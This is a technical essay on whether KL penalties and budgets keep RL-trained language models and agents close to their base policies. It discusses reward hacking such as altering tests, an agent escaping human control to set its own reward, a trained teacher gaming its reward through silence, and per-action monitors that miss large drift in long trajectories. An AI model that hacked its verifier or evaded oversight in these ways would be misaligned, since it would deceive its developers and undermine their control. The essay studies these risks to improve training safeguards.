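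The theorem is that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible utility while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator within a limit. That limit depends on a constant and on how many bits it takes to describe the utility function, the event and a number connected with the target utility. It doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved, or on how long the policy runs after the switch.

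More training data helps very little. Some simple events stop being unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. The optimizer can also imitate the base policy until such an event occurs, without adding any KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget.

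The argument implies danger only if we also assume that earning nearly maximal reward is bad. Their example is an agent that can secure the highest reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward signal. They argue that limiting total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, would be worse than limiting KL divergence, because the best policy under that limit raises the probability of reward-maximizing actions only. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the base policy.

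The theorem is hard to turn into a number of nats. Cohen and colleagues describe the constant as small, covering the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but don't calculate it. If the whole description took 500 bits, the bound would be about 350 nats, far above the KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues used. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, and a real language model may give these switches more or less probability than the ideal predictor does. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether 10 or 20 nats is enough to make a real model behave badly.

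### The teacher that stopped replying

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model that had not yet been tuned as an assistant. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and another was the base policy for a teacher, which they trained with PPO. After each student turn, a small classifier scored how positive the student's words were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

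They first tried the usual KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, but couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the teacher had found a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher never improved. They therefore built a policy with a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats. They trained it seven times and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

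The teachers learned to send empty turns. The student tended to reply with an empty turn too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added little divergence. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly the whole budget trying to force silence but did not succeed every time.

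OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It also preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%, so the larger KL budget made the result worse.

Spreading the same total KL budget over longer conversations did not make the teachers safer. When Cohen and colleagues retrained them on conversations of 512 tokens, which halved the average divergence per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at a budget of 10 nats and rose at 20 nats.

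A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain if the base policy shows it once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who answers a student's remarks with repeated silence, though this is a guess and they didn't count such conversations in any training data. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed within 10 nats of the base policy but moved further than that from the people the base policy imitates.

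The harm was trivial, and the experiment confirms only part of the theory. In the theory, a behaviour is simple because it is the best one for the reward. Silence was simple and probably the best behaviour for this reward, but that was not why it was simple. The base model may also have made silence easy for a reason unrelated to careful uncertainty about people, such as a tendency to continue any pattern already in the text. The cause makes little difference to a developer who relies on a KL budget, because ordinary reinforcement learning found a policy worse than the base model within a strict limit of 10 nats, even with a bounded reward.

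### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy so that it no longer gives probability to actions merely because it can't rule them out. Their *pessimistic imitator*, which comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis in the set.

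Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives the actions "continue", "stop" and "disable the alarm" probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. The pessimistic imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it continues with probability 50%, stops with probability 30% and never disables the alarm. The remaining 20% measures how much the hypotheses differ, and is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

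If the set of hypotheses includes the true description of the trusted person, the imitator never makes an action more likely than that person would. A policy within b nats of the imitator is then also within b nats of the person, which an ordinary imitator does not guarantee. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the person would never take, so no finite KL limit allows that action. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the developer keeps enough hypotheses, but a larger set leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

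The agent asks less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. That bound still allows the probability to fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The exact method requires far too much computation, and no leading language model uses anything like it. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, as Coste and colleagues did with reward scores. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could miss the same plausible hypothesis. The method also needs people available to answer, and holding an AI system close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses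 human ability.

Even an exact version would rule out only what the trusted people never do, so a small KL budget would still allow common faults such as flattery.

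## Outcome-based reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models and agents without a KL budget or penalty. They reward an attempt when a program confirms its result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. This objective doesn't refer to the base policy, so the claim that training stays near that policy needs other evidence. Some experiments suggest that policies that learn only from their own attempts tend to stay fairly close to it even without a penalty.

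### A group of attempts and a check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program that gives each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the verifier runs once, when the attempt ends, and earlier tokens get no reward. A policy's average reward is therefore its success rate.

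GRPO, the algorithm from the experiments with AI judges, turns these marks into an update in four steps.

1. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier marks each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each attempt's own mark. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.

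If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If only one passes, its advantage is about 0.94 and each failure's is about −0.06, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which strengthens this effect. When all the attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

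Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two large open-weight models, describes a run that filters out such groups. The training method also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless or harmful step becomes more likely whenever the attempt passes. To counter this, Xiaomi adds separate penalties for errors a program can detect, such as malformed tool calls.

A verifier can reward only what it checks. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) defined their correctness reward as 1 if the answer contains the right result and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would also reward an answer that listed every plausible number. They compared several kinds of answers to 200 mathematics questions, including bare five-token answers that they wrote to imitate memorization. Under the pass-or-fail reward, a bare correct answer had the same advantage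 as a concise, well-reasoned solution.

### Which recipes still have a penalty

GRPO, the algorithm used to train the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, originally included a KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that its objective combines expected reward with a penalty for diverging from the base model. Some researchers still include the penalty by default. The open training library open-instruct uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05, according to *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook.

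Ayoub and colleagues keep the KL penalty but compute it against a reference model that they update during training, so the penalty doesn't cap the total distance from the original model.

Other recipes have no KL penalty. Dymetman cites the 2025 papers behind DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO, for the argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. A model that has to learn to check its work and try again over thousands of tokens must write quite differently from its base model, and the penalty adds up over those tokens. Xiaomi's objective also has no KL term.

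Lambert reports the same change in several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. While training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient to zero in the final recipe.

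Lambert's wider justification is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This is plausible for a mathematics problem with one right answer, because a strange output scores well only if its answer is right, but less so for a software task whose tests cover only part of the request. A developer who drops the penalty relies on the verifier for the protection the penalty gave.

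Several of these recipes restrain the policy in another way, by ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much since they were written. They do this because the policy that learns from an attempt may differ from the *sampling policy*, the one that wrote it. Updates can take place while a long attempt is still being written, and the programs for writing and for training compute slightly different probabilities. Lambert says that this drift from the sampling policy has become the main source of failure. In TMax, the instabilities grew once an attempt went past ten turns and were absent below five.

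Such a rule limits how much the policy can change on each batch of attempts, but not how much it can change over the whole of training. Xiaomi's initial settings leave a token out of the update if it has become less than a fifth, or more than five times, as likely as when the policy generated it. With each new batch, the comparison restarts from the policy that generated that batch. A token that became five times as likely over each of ten successive batches would end up almost ten million times as likely as at the start.

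All of these recipes come from academic work or from companies that release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the penalty coefficients, reference policies or measured divergences of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how far training moved those models from their base distributions or whether a penalty limited the change.

### More computation does not mean more distance

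Reinforcement learning now uses far more computation than the experiments that introduced the KL penalty. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used two million samples in their main runs. Each continuation had at most 24 tokens, for a total of at most 48 million. In a single step of Xiaomi's run, the policy makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 attempts in all, and learns from 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. That is at least 56 times as many tokens as in an entire 2019 run. Xiaomi's published timeline covers 30 steps, or about 750,000 attempts and 80 to 110 billion tokens.

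Two projects seven years apart can't establish a growth rate for the industry, but Xiaomi's figures show why developers keep spending. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. As spending increased, both models' scores on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose steadily, from 58.4 to 72.6 for the larger model and from 48.7 to 65.7 for the smaller one.

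Such spending is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, though a critic of the argument from limits might use it as one. In the larger model's run, making attempts took 43.8% of the cost and grading them took 12.7%, and neither changes the policy. A larger group or batch mostly gives a more accurate estimate of which direction to move the policy, without moving it further. Attempts at tasks that the policy always or never solves don't move it at all, however much they cost. If a policy has already reached the best point under its objective, more training should leave it there.

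A small training run can also move a policy far from its base. With a high enough learning rate, a few hundred updates on one narrow task can destroy a model's other abilities. Only the divergence measures that distance, and a recipe without a reference policy doesn't need to compute it.

More computation makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. Suppose a shortcut works on every task and the policy uses it in one attempt per million on average. A run of 750,000 attempts has about an even chance of including the shortcut, while a run of 10,000 has a 1% chance. Once an attempt that uses the shortcut has passed, training can make the shortcut more common.

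### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no explicit KL term. They used a 3-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model for picking up a can. For comparison, they trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and they ran both methods with dozens of settings.

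Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could both reach high performance on the new task. As they improved, models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly the same performance on unrelated tests, whereas models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost older abilities. At the same accuracy, the models trained with reinforcement learning also had a smaller KL divergence from their base model.

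A toy version of the experiment shows why. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 4 and 8 are both correct for an image of a 4. If the network already tends to answer 4, it will mostly try 4 during reinforcement learning, be rewarded for it, and keep giving that answer. Training on a set of example answers might instead teach it to answer 8 for every even digit, which is just as correct but much further from its original behavior.

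Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to the base because the policy learns from its own attempts or because it learns from failures. Training only on the policy's own passing attempts kept it about as close to the base as GRPO did. Training that included failures, but used answers written by other models, let it drift about as far as supervised fine-tuning did. So the policy stays close because it learns from its own attempts. In the toy version, supervised training on the closest set of fully correct answers preserved even more than reinforcement learning did.

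They also prove that, in an idealized setting, training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest policy that always passes. The theorem requires the set of available policies to be *convex*, meaning that any blend of two available policies is also available. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, so the theorem explains the tendency in the experiments but doesn't guarantee the same result in a real training run.

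In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, once with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and once with zero. The gain on the trained task and the loss on other tasks were similar with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow formatting instructions. The other tasks included two sets of safety tests. When they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model an arithmetic game, GRPO raised its accuracy by 60 points with no average loss on the other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning gained 26 points on the game and lost 36 on the other tasks.

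The results may be similar because a coefficient of 0.05 barely restrains a policy whose reward is at most 1. Under this penalty, the optimal policy can raise the probability of a passing output relative to a failing one by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Even if the base policy passed only once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy would fail only about twice in a million. Removing the penalty therefore leaves the optimal policy's success rate almost unchanged.

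Both papers are somewhat reassuring. Removing the penalty does not by itself make a policy produce gibberish, and learning from its own attempts seems to limit changes that the task does not require. But if the verifier rewards a hack, moving towards that hack counts as a change the task requires.

The link between forgetting and divergence is also a weaker guide to new bad behaviour than it may seem. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from the toy network, and Shenfeld and colleagues report 0.71 for language models. Chen and colleagues found that the link didn't always hold in their experiments. The best predictor of forgetting was also KL(base ‖ new), which weights each output by its probability under the base policy, rather than the usual KL(new ‖ base). If training raises a hack's probability from one in a billion to one half, KL(base ‖ new) is 0.69 nats, the same as for a hack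 that starts at one in 10,000. KL(new ‖ base) is 9.7 nats for the first hack and 3.9 for the second. A model can therefore retain everything it knew and still learn a behaviour that its base almost never showed.

Even though they learned from their own attempts, the unpenalized policies of Gao and colleagues drifted steadily, and those of Liu and colleagues exploited their judges. Lambert shows the log of a run on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in which the developers measured the divergence but didn't penalize it. Over about a million attempts, the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. He rightly calls this a healthy shape, but the divergence had no fixed limit.

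### Whether training goes beyond the base model

A related argument for optimism is that training on outcomes mostly selects among solutions the base model could already find. The evidence is based on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Dymetman cites studies from 2025 and 2026, by Yue and colleagues among others, in which training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level.

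Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts, and after training it solves 70 of them every time and the other 30 never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 70%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 99 of them, while the trained model would still solve only 70. Training has made the model far more useful for anyone who wants a single answer, but the model can now solve fewer of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

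If the base model passes once in k attempts, the policy can learn to pass every time without moving far from the base model. Sampling only from the base model's passing attempts gives a KL divergence from the base model of about ln k nats, or 5.5 nats for k = 256. On this view, outcome-based training resembles best-of-n sampling with a fairly modest n, and the optimist's premise still holds without the KL penalty.

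A high pass@k can overstate what the base model knows, because the verifier may check only the final answer. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. A trained model that derives the answer has learned something new, even if the base model's pass@k was already high.

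The other problem is that a narrow policy can be far from its base model. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of 80% given the tokens before it. A policy that always wrote this exact solution would have a divergence of 223 nats, even though the base model could have written it too. If the base model passes in 5% of its attempts, always passing requires only 3 nats, so the other 220 come from never producing any of the other correct solutions. The fall in pass@k is a sign of this narrowing, so it is much better evidence that the solutions aren't new than that the policy stays close to the base model.

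Training can lead a policy to solutions that the base model would not find in any realistic number of attempts. It can only reward solutions that the policy produces, but each update changes what the policy produces next. For example, a policy that has learned to test its code on easy tasks may begin to solve harder ones that it always failed before, and those successes then shape later updates.

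Some evidence shows that the skills carry over. Xiaomi trained a model in four simple *harnesses*, the software through which an agent reads files and runs commands, and tested it in three others. Its average success rate in those three rose from about 50% to 66%. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues on navigating streets from images. After reinforcement learning with directions such as north and east, accuracy with left and right rose from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Neither experiment compared the trained model with a base model given hundreds of attempts, so the results support broad learning but don't show whether the solutions are new.

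For safety, how often a model produces a solution matters more than whether the solution came from the base model or from RL. If a base model hacks a test once in 10,000 attempts, RL that makes it do so on every attempt adds no new ability by the pass@k standard, even though the hack is now 10,000 times as frequent.

### The best policy for a pass-or-fail reward

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes very simple when every reward is 0 or 1. Passing outputs have their base probability multiplied by e^(1/β), failing ones keep theirs, and everything is then rescaled. If the base policy passes with probability A, the best policy passes with probability

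A·e^(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A·e^(1/β) )

Dymetman shows that the effect of β depends strongly on A, the base policy's pass rate. A target pass rate of 90% requires β = 0.45 if the base policy passes half the time, and β = 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time. He suggests that developers choose the pass rate they want and calculate β from it, since a pass rate means the same thing for every model.

As β shrinks towards zero, the success rate approaches 1, and the best policy approaches the base policy conditioned on passing. Failing outputs disappear, and passing ones keep the relative probabilities they had. One could sample from this limit without any training, by drawing attempts from the base policy until one passes. Its KL divergence from the base policy is

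−ln A

which is 0.7 nats for a base pass rate of 50%, 3.0 for 5% and 6.9 for one in a thousand. No output becomes more than 1/A times as likely, so the ideal policy has the same guarantee as a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction A of its options.

The best theoretical argument for verifiable rewards is that a pass-or-fail verifier can at worst score an exploit the same as a correct honest solution, while a reward model can score it far higher. On tasks that the base policy often solves, the ideal result of training is a mild change to that policy.

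The guarantee is much weaker on hard tasks. Suppose the base policy passes by a hack, such as altering the tests, in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. The table shows how the share of hacks among the ideal policy's attempts depends on how often the base policy passes without hacking.

| Honest success under the base policy | Share of passing attempts that are hacks | KL divergence of the ideal policy (nats) |
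|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 6.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 8.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 9.2 |

In the second row the base policy passes 11 times in 10,000 attempts, and one of those 11 passes is a hack. In the last row it passes about 1.01 times in 10,000, and almost all of those passes are hacks. The hack is equally rare under the base policy in every row, so the difference comes entirely from how hard the task is to solve honestly.

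A KL penalty can't raise the proportion of honest successes to hacks, because both score 1. A larger β only makes the policy fail more often. A KL budget also doesn't separate policies that hack often from those that hack rarely very well, because a policy with 99% hacks is only 2.4 nats further from the base than one with 9%.

Changing the ratio of hacks to honest successes before training starts does help. If a developer first teaches the model enough to raise honest success from one in a million to one in a hundred, the hack share falls from 99% to 1%, provided that hacks don't also become more common. Fixing the verifier so that it catches 99% of the hacks would lower the share in the second row from 9% to about 0.1%, but the share in the last row would still be 50%. As developers move on to tasks that their models can barely do, they need increasingly accurate verifiers to keep the hack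 share from rising.

### How real training departs from the ideal

As β becomes very small, the optimum of the objective approaches the ideal policy. With no penalty, the ideal policy is no longer the unique optimum, because every policy that always passes scores 1, including one that repeats a single memorized solution and one that hacks every time. The reward also doesn't keep the reasoning readable, since two attempts with the same final answer get the same score even if a person can't understand the reasoning in one of them. The policy a run ends up with depends on how training proceeds.

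On hard tasks, the result of training depends heavily on chance. At a base pass rate of 11 in 10,000, only about 1.7% of groups of 16 attempts contain a pass. When one does, the passing attempt gets an advantage of about 0.94, and the policy shifts towards whatever that attempt did. This first pass has a 9% chance of being a hack. A real run may end up hacking nearly always or hardly ever, depending on which passes it samples early, whereas the ideal policy would mix hacks and honest work in fixed proportions.

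Gradient descent also tends to favour whichever way of passing is already more common. In the simplest case, where the policy stores a separate adjustable score for each output, a passing output's score is expected to rise in proportion to the output's current probability. If an honest solution is ten times as common as a hack, its score is expected to rise ten times as much, so it becomes even more common relative to the hack. The reverse happens if the hack starts out more common. The 9% in the table may therefore be too high for such a policy, and the 99% too low.

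When training reinforces one output of a neural network, it also changes the probability of similar outputs on other tasks. Honest solutions to a thousand different programming tasks have little in common, but one trick for altering tests might work on all of them. Each success with the trick then makes the model more likely to use it on every task, so the trick can spread faster than its frequency on any single task would predict.

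Dymetman's explanation is that a network may be unable to condition exactly on a pass, because doing so may require careful coordination between distant tokens. Repeating one passing output is easy, since the network only has to memorize the next token at each step. If β is small, even a slight advantage in success rate outweighs a large increase in divergence, so training favors a narrow policy that almost always passes over a broad one that passes a little less often.

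He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35% of the time under the base policy. The trained policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first. It puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The ideal policy would spread its probability over all nine passing sequences.

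In this example, a larger penalty avoids the collapse but leads to more failures. The small coefficients usually used to keep a model close to its base can't prevent it. Even a policy that could represent the ideal collapsed when β was small enough, so the limited network is only part of the cause. The example has just 27 possible outputs, so it doesn't definitely show how severe the effect is in a large model, though it fits the loss of variety that other researchers have measured with pass@k.

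Developers also change the reward so that passing attempts no longer all score the same. Xiaomi multiplies the test result by quality scores on some tasks and subtracts points for length. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor for each reasoning token. They prove that if the discount is mild enough, the best policy is the one with the shortest attempts among those with the highest success rate.

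This saves computation, but that proof counts a hack that passes the verifier as a success, and hacks are often shorter than honest solutions. With a discount of 0.9999 per token, an honest solution of 10,000 tokens scores 0.37 and a hack of 1,000 tokens scores 0.90. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, this difference multiplies the odds of the hack relative to the honest solution by about 46,000. In the case where hacks made up 9% of passing attempts, they would now make up 99.98%.

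Quality scores can instead discourage a hack if the grader detects it. Han and colleagues propose a self-aligned reward that compares how predictable an answer is with and without the question. It gives answers without reasoning a much lower advantage than reasoned ones, even when both are correct. However, such additions bring back some of the risks of a learned score.

Another remedy is to train the policy to match the ideal policy directly. KL(policy ‖ ideal) can't serve as the objective, because it is infinite for any network that gives failing outputs any probability. KL(ideal ‖ policy) is finite, and it rewards the policy for covering all the ways of passing. Dymetman points to experiments he did with Kruszewski and colleagues that use such alternatives to preserve variety. A policy that matched the ideal exactly would not collapse onto a few outputs, but it would still reproduce the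 hack shares in the table, including the 99%.

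## Long tasks: how small departures add up

An agent that writes software or browses the web may generate 100,000 tokens in one attempt, hundreds of times as many as in a chatbot's reply. Its policy can differ unnoticeably from the base policy at each token and still behave very differently over the whole attempt. The protection a KL limit provides on such tasks therefore depends on whether it applies to each token or to the whole attempt.

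### The divergence of a whole attempt

The probability of a trajectory is a product. It contains the probability of the prompt, the policy's probability for each token given everything before it, and the environment's probability for each response, such as the output of a command. The new policy and the base policy get the same prompts and act in the same environment, so those factors cancel when we divide one product by the other. Only the token probabilities remain:

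new(trajectory) / base(trajectory) = product over tokens of new(token | history) / base(token | history)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging over the trajectories that the new policy produces then gives the chain rule:

KL(whole attempt) = sum over tokens of the average KL(next token | history)

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves this for plain text, and *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves it for interactions with an environment. The average at each token covers only the histories that the new policy reaches, so a departure after any other history adds nothing.

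A policy that diverges from the base policy by 0.001 nats per token accumulates 0.3 nats over a 300-token reply and 100 nats over a 100,000-token agent run. The table shows how common a behaviour could become at each total if the base policy produces it once in a million attempts.

| Tokens in the attempt | Total KL divergence at 0.001 nats per token | Highest possible frequency of the behaviour |
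|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100% |

At 100 nats, a policy could always do something that the base policy would do about once in 10^43 attempts.

Very slight departures at each token can add up to a large KL divergence over a long task. Suppose that at every token the base policy chooses between two equally likely options, and the new policy picks one of them 52.2% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 0.001 nats per token. In a 300-token reply, the new policy would pick that option about 157 times instead of 150, a difference well within chance. Over 100,000 tokens, it would pick it about 52,200 times instead of 50,000. That is 14 standard deviations above the base policy's average, so the base policy would practically never pick it that often.

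There is some evidence that small departures add up this way in trained agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how probable an agent's actions were under its base policy on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. After reinforcement learning, the agent's individual actions were still plausible under the base policy, and they weren't consistently better than the base policy's own. A monitor that only flags single actions that are improbable under the base policy could therefore miss a large change in the whole attempt.

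### Why a per-token average loosens with length

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the chain rule to write the total divergence as the length of the attempt times the average divergence per token. If a developer holds the average fixed, the total grows in proportion to length, and guarantees about reward weaken. At 0.001 nats per token, the earlier √(d/2) limit on how much the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can change is 0.39 for a 300-token reply. At 2,000 tokens it reaches 1, the largest change possible, so it gives no guarantee for replies of that length or longer.

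A KL penalty has the same problem. With a coefficient of 0.05 on the total divergence, a policy 100 nats from its base loses 5 points, far more than the one point it can earn by passing a test. If the objective averages the divergence per token over a 100,000-token attempt, the same policy loses only 0.00005 points. A developer who averages would have to multiply the coefficient by the number of tokens in the attempt to get the same restraint.

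An average also lets the policy concentrate its departures. A total of 100 nats could come from twenty decisions at 5 nats each, with all other tokens unchanged. The base policy would make each of those decisions less than 1% of the time.

A strict limit at every token prevents this concentration but not the slow accumulation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), an analysis of how training with verifiable rewards changes individual tokens, bounds how far a mixture of two models can diverge from one of them. The mixture uses the first model for each token unless the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold, in which case it uses the second. Its total divergence from the second model is at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens that come from the first, so this limit also grows with length.

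### Selecting at every step

Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness if a developer applies it repeatedly within one attempt. An agent might propose four next actions, carry out the one with the highest score, and then propose four more. *CoDe* (2025), a method for steering image generators, gives the bound for this kind of procedure as the usual best-of-n bound times the number of selections. The usual bound for best-of-4 is 0.64 nats, so 50 selections allow up to about 32 nats.

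The extra divergence requires almost no extra computation. Fifty rounds of four candidate steps take about as many tokens as four complete attempts. Reaching the same bound with a single round of best-of-n would take about 180 trillion complete attempts. Beirami and colleagues describe step-by-step selection as a simple form of tree search and expect its effective n to grow exponentially with the number of selections.

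Suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular steps, and the base policy takes each with probability 10% once it has taken the previous ones. The base policy then completes the plan once in ten billion attempts. Choosing the best of four complete attempts raises this to at most four in ten billion. But if best-of-4 is applied at every step, and the scorer always ranks the harmful step highest, the agent takes each harmful step with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, and completes the plan about once in 43,000 attempts.

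Frequent selection can allow a large divergence from the base distribution even in a short reply. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method that selects among candidate blocks of 16 tokens, aiming to score well on several reward models at once. The approximate upper bound on divergence was 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block and 27.7 nats with 16. Selecting the best of 16 finished replies would have allowed only 1.8 nats. The lowest of the rewards rose from 0.68 to 1.27 as the number of candidates grew, so developers have a reason to select often.

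These are upper bounds. If the base policy puts nearly all its probability on one next action, the candidates will be nearly the same and selecting among them will change little.

### What a cap on the total still guarantees

KL divergence is still useful for long tasks. An outcome such as "the agent deleted the database" covers many trajectories, and grouping trajectories can never increase the KL divergence. A cap on the divergence of the whole attempt therefore limits how much more likely any outcome can become, however long the attempt is. Under a cap of 1 nat, an outcome that the base policy produces once in a million attempts can occur in at most 9.5% of the optimized policy's attempts.

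Per-token control fails on long tasks, but a total KL cap is no weaker on them than on short ones. This fits the experiment in which Cohen and colleagues trained a simulated teacher. Doubling the length of the conversations under the same total budget did not make the teacher safer, though a budget of 10 nats was already too much.

A tight cap on total KL divergence also blocks useful behaviour. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the base policy gets each one right with probability 90%, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The base policy succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the closest policy that always succeeds is 5.3 nats away. With 500 steps, the distance is 52.7 nats. A budget large enough for reliable work on the longer task would also let the agent guarantee any outcome that the base policy produces once in 10^22 attempts. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which lowers these figures,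 but the distance still tends to grow with the number of steps where the base policy is unreliable.

Changes of style use up the budget as well. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) applies the chain rule to split the divergence at each step into two parts:

KL(tokens) = KL(decisions) + average KL(wording, given the decision)

Changes in wording already add much more KL divergence than changes in decisions in a 400-token reply, and the gap is far larger on long tasks. If an agent writes slightly terser notes, at 0.002 nats per token, that adds 200 nats over 100,000 tokens. Raising the chance that it deletes a protected file from 5% to 10% adds only 0.02 nats. A cap of 10 nats on the total would therefore rule out the harmless change in style while easily allowing the doubled risk of deletion.

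A cap on decisions alone would avoid some of this waste. It is most practical when a program can recognize decisions, for example by treating all text that leads to the same command as one action. The paper also proves that when reward and consequences depend only on the decision, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the base policy's wording, so the penalty reduces to one on decisions. This result fails if the reward depends on wording or length, and a real training run can drift in wording even when the best policy would not.

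### When a few actions lead somewhere new

A small change in behaviour can also take an agent into situations that the base policy rarely reaches. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, for language models, the divergence between the contexts two policies reach by token t is at most t − 1 times the largest divergence at any one token. At 0.001 nats per token, the contexts can differ by up to 1 nat after 1,000 tokens, even though the two policies give nearly the same next-token probabilities in each context.

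*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates how small departures add up with a simulated insulin pump. The proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looks normal, but the shortfall accumulates until the patient's glucose is usually far outside the healthy range. A reward that was reasonable for the states the base policy visits can be badly wrong in these new states.

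They propose to penalize divergence between the states that the two policies visit instead of divergence between their actions. The quantity to compare is a policy's *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Their theorem assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the states and actions of the base policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

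( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ) / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 9, the bound is negative and the policy could be worse than the base. The proxy may be arbitrarily wrong in states that the base policy rarely visits, because reaching them often makes χ² large.

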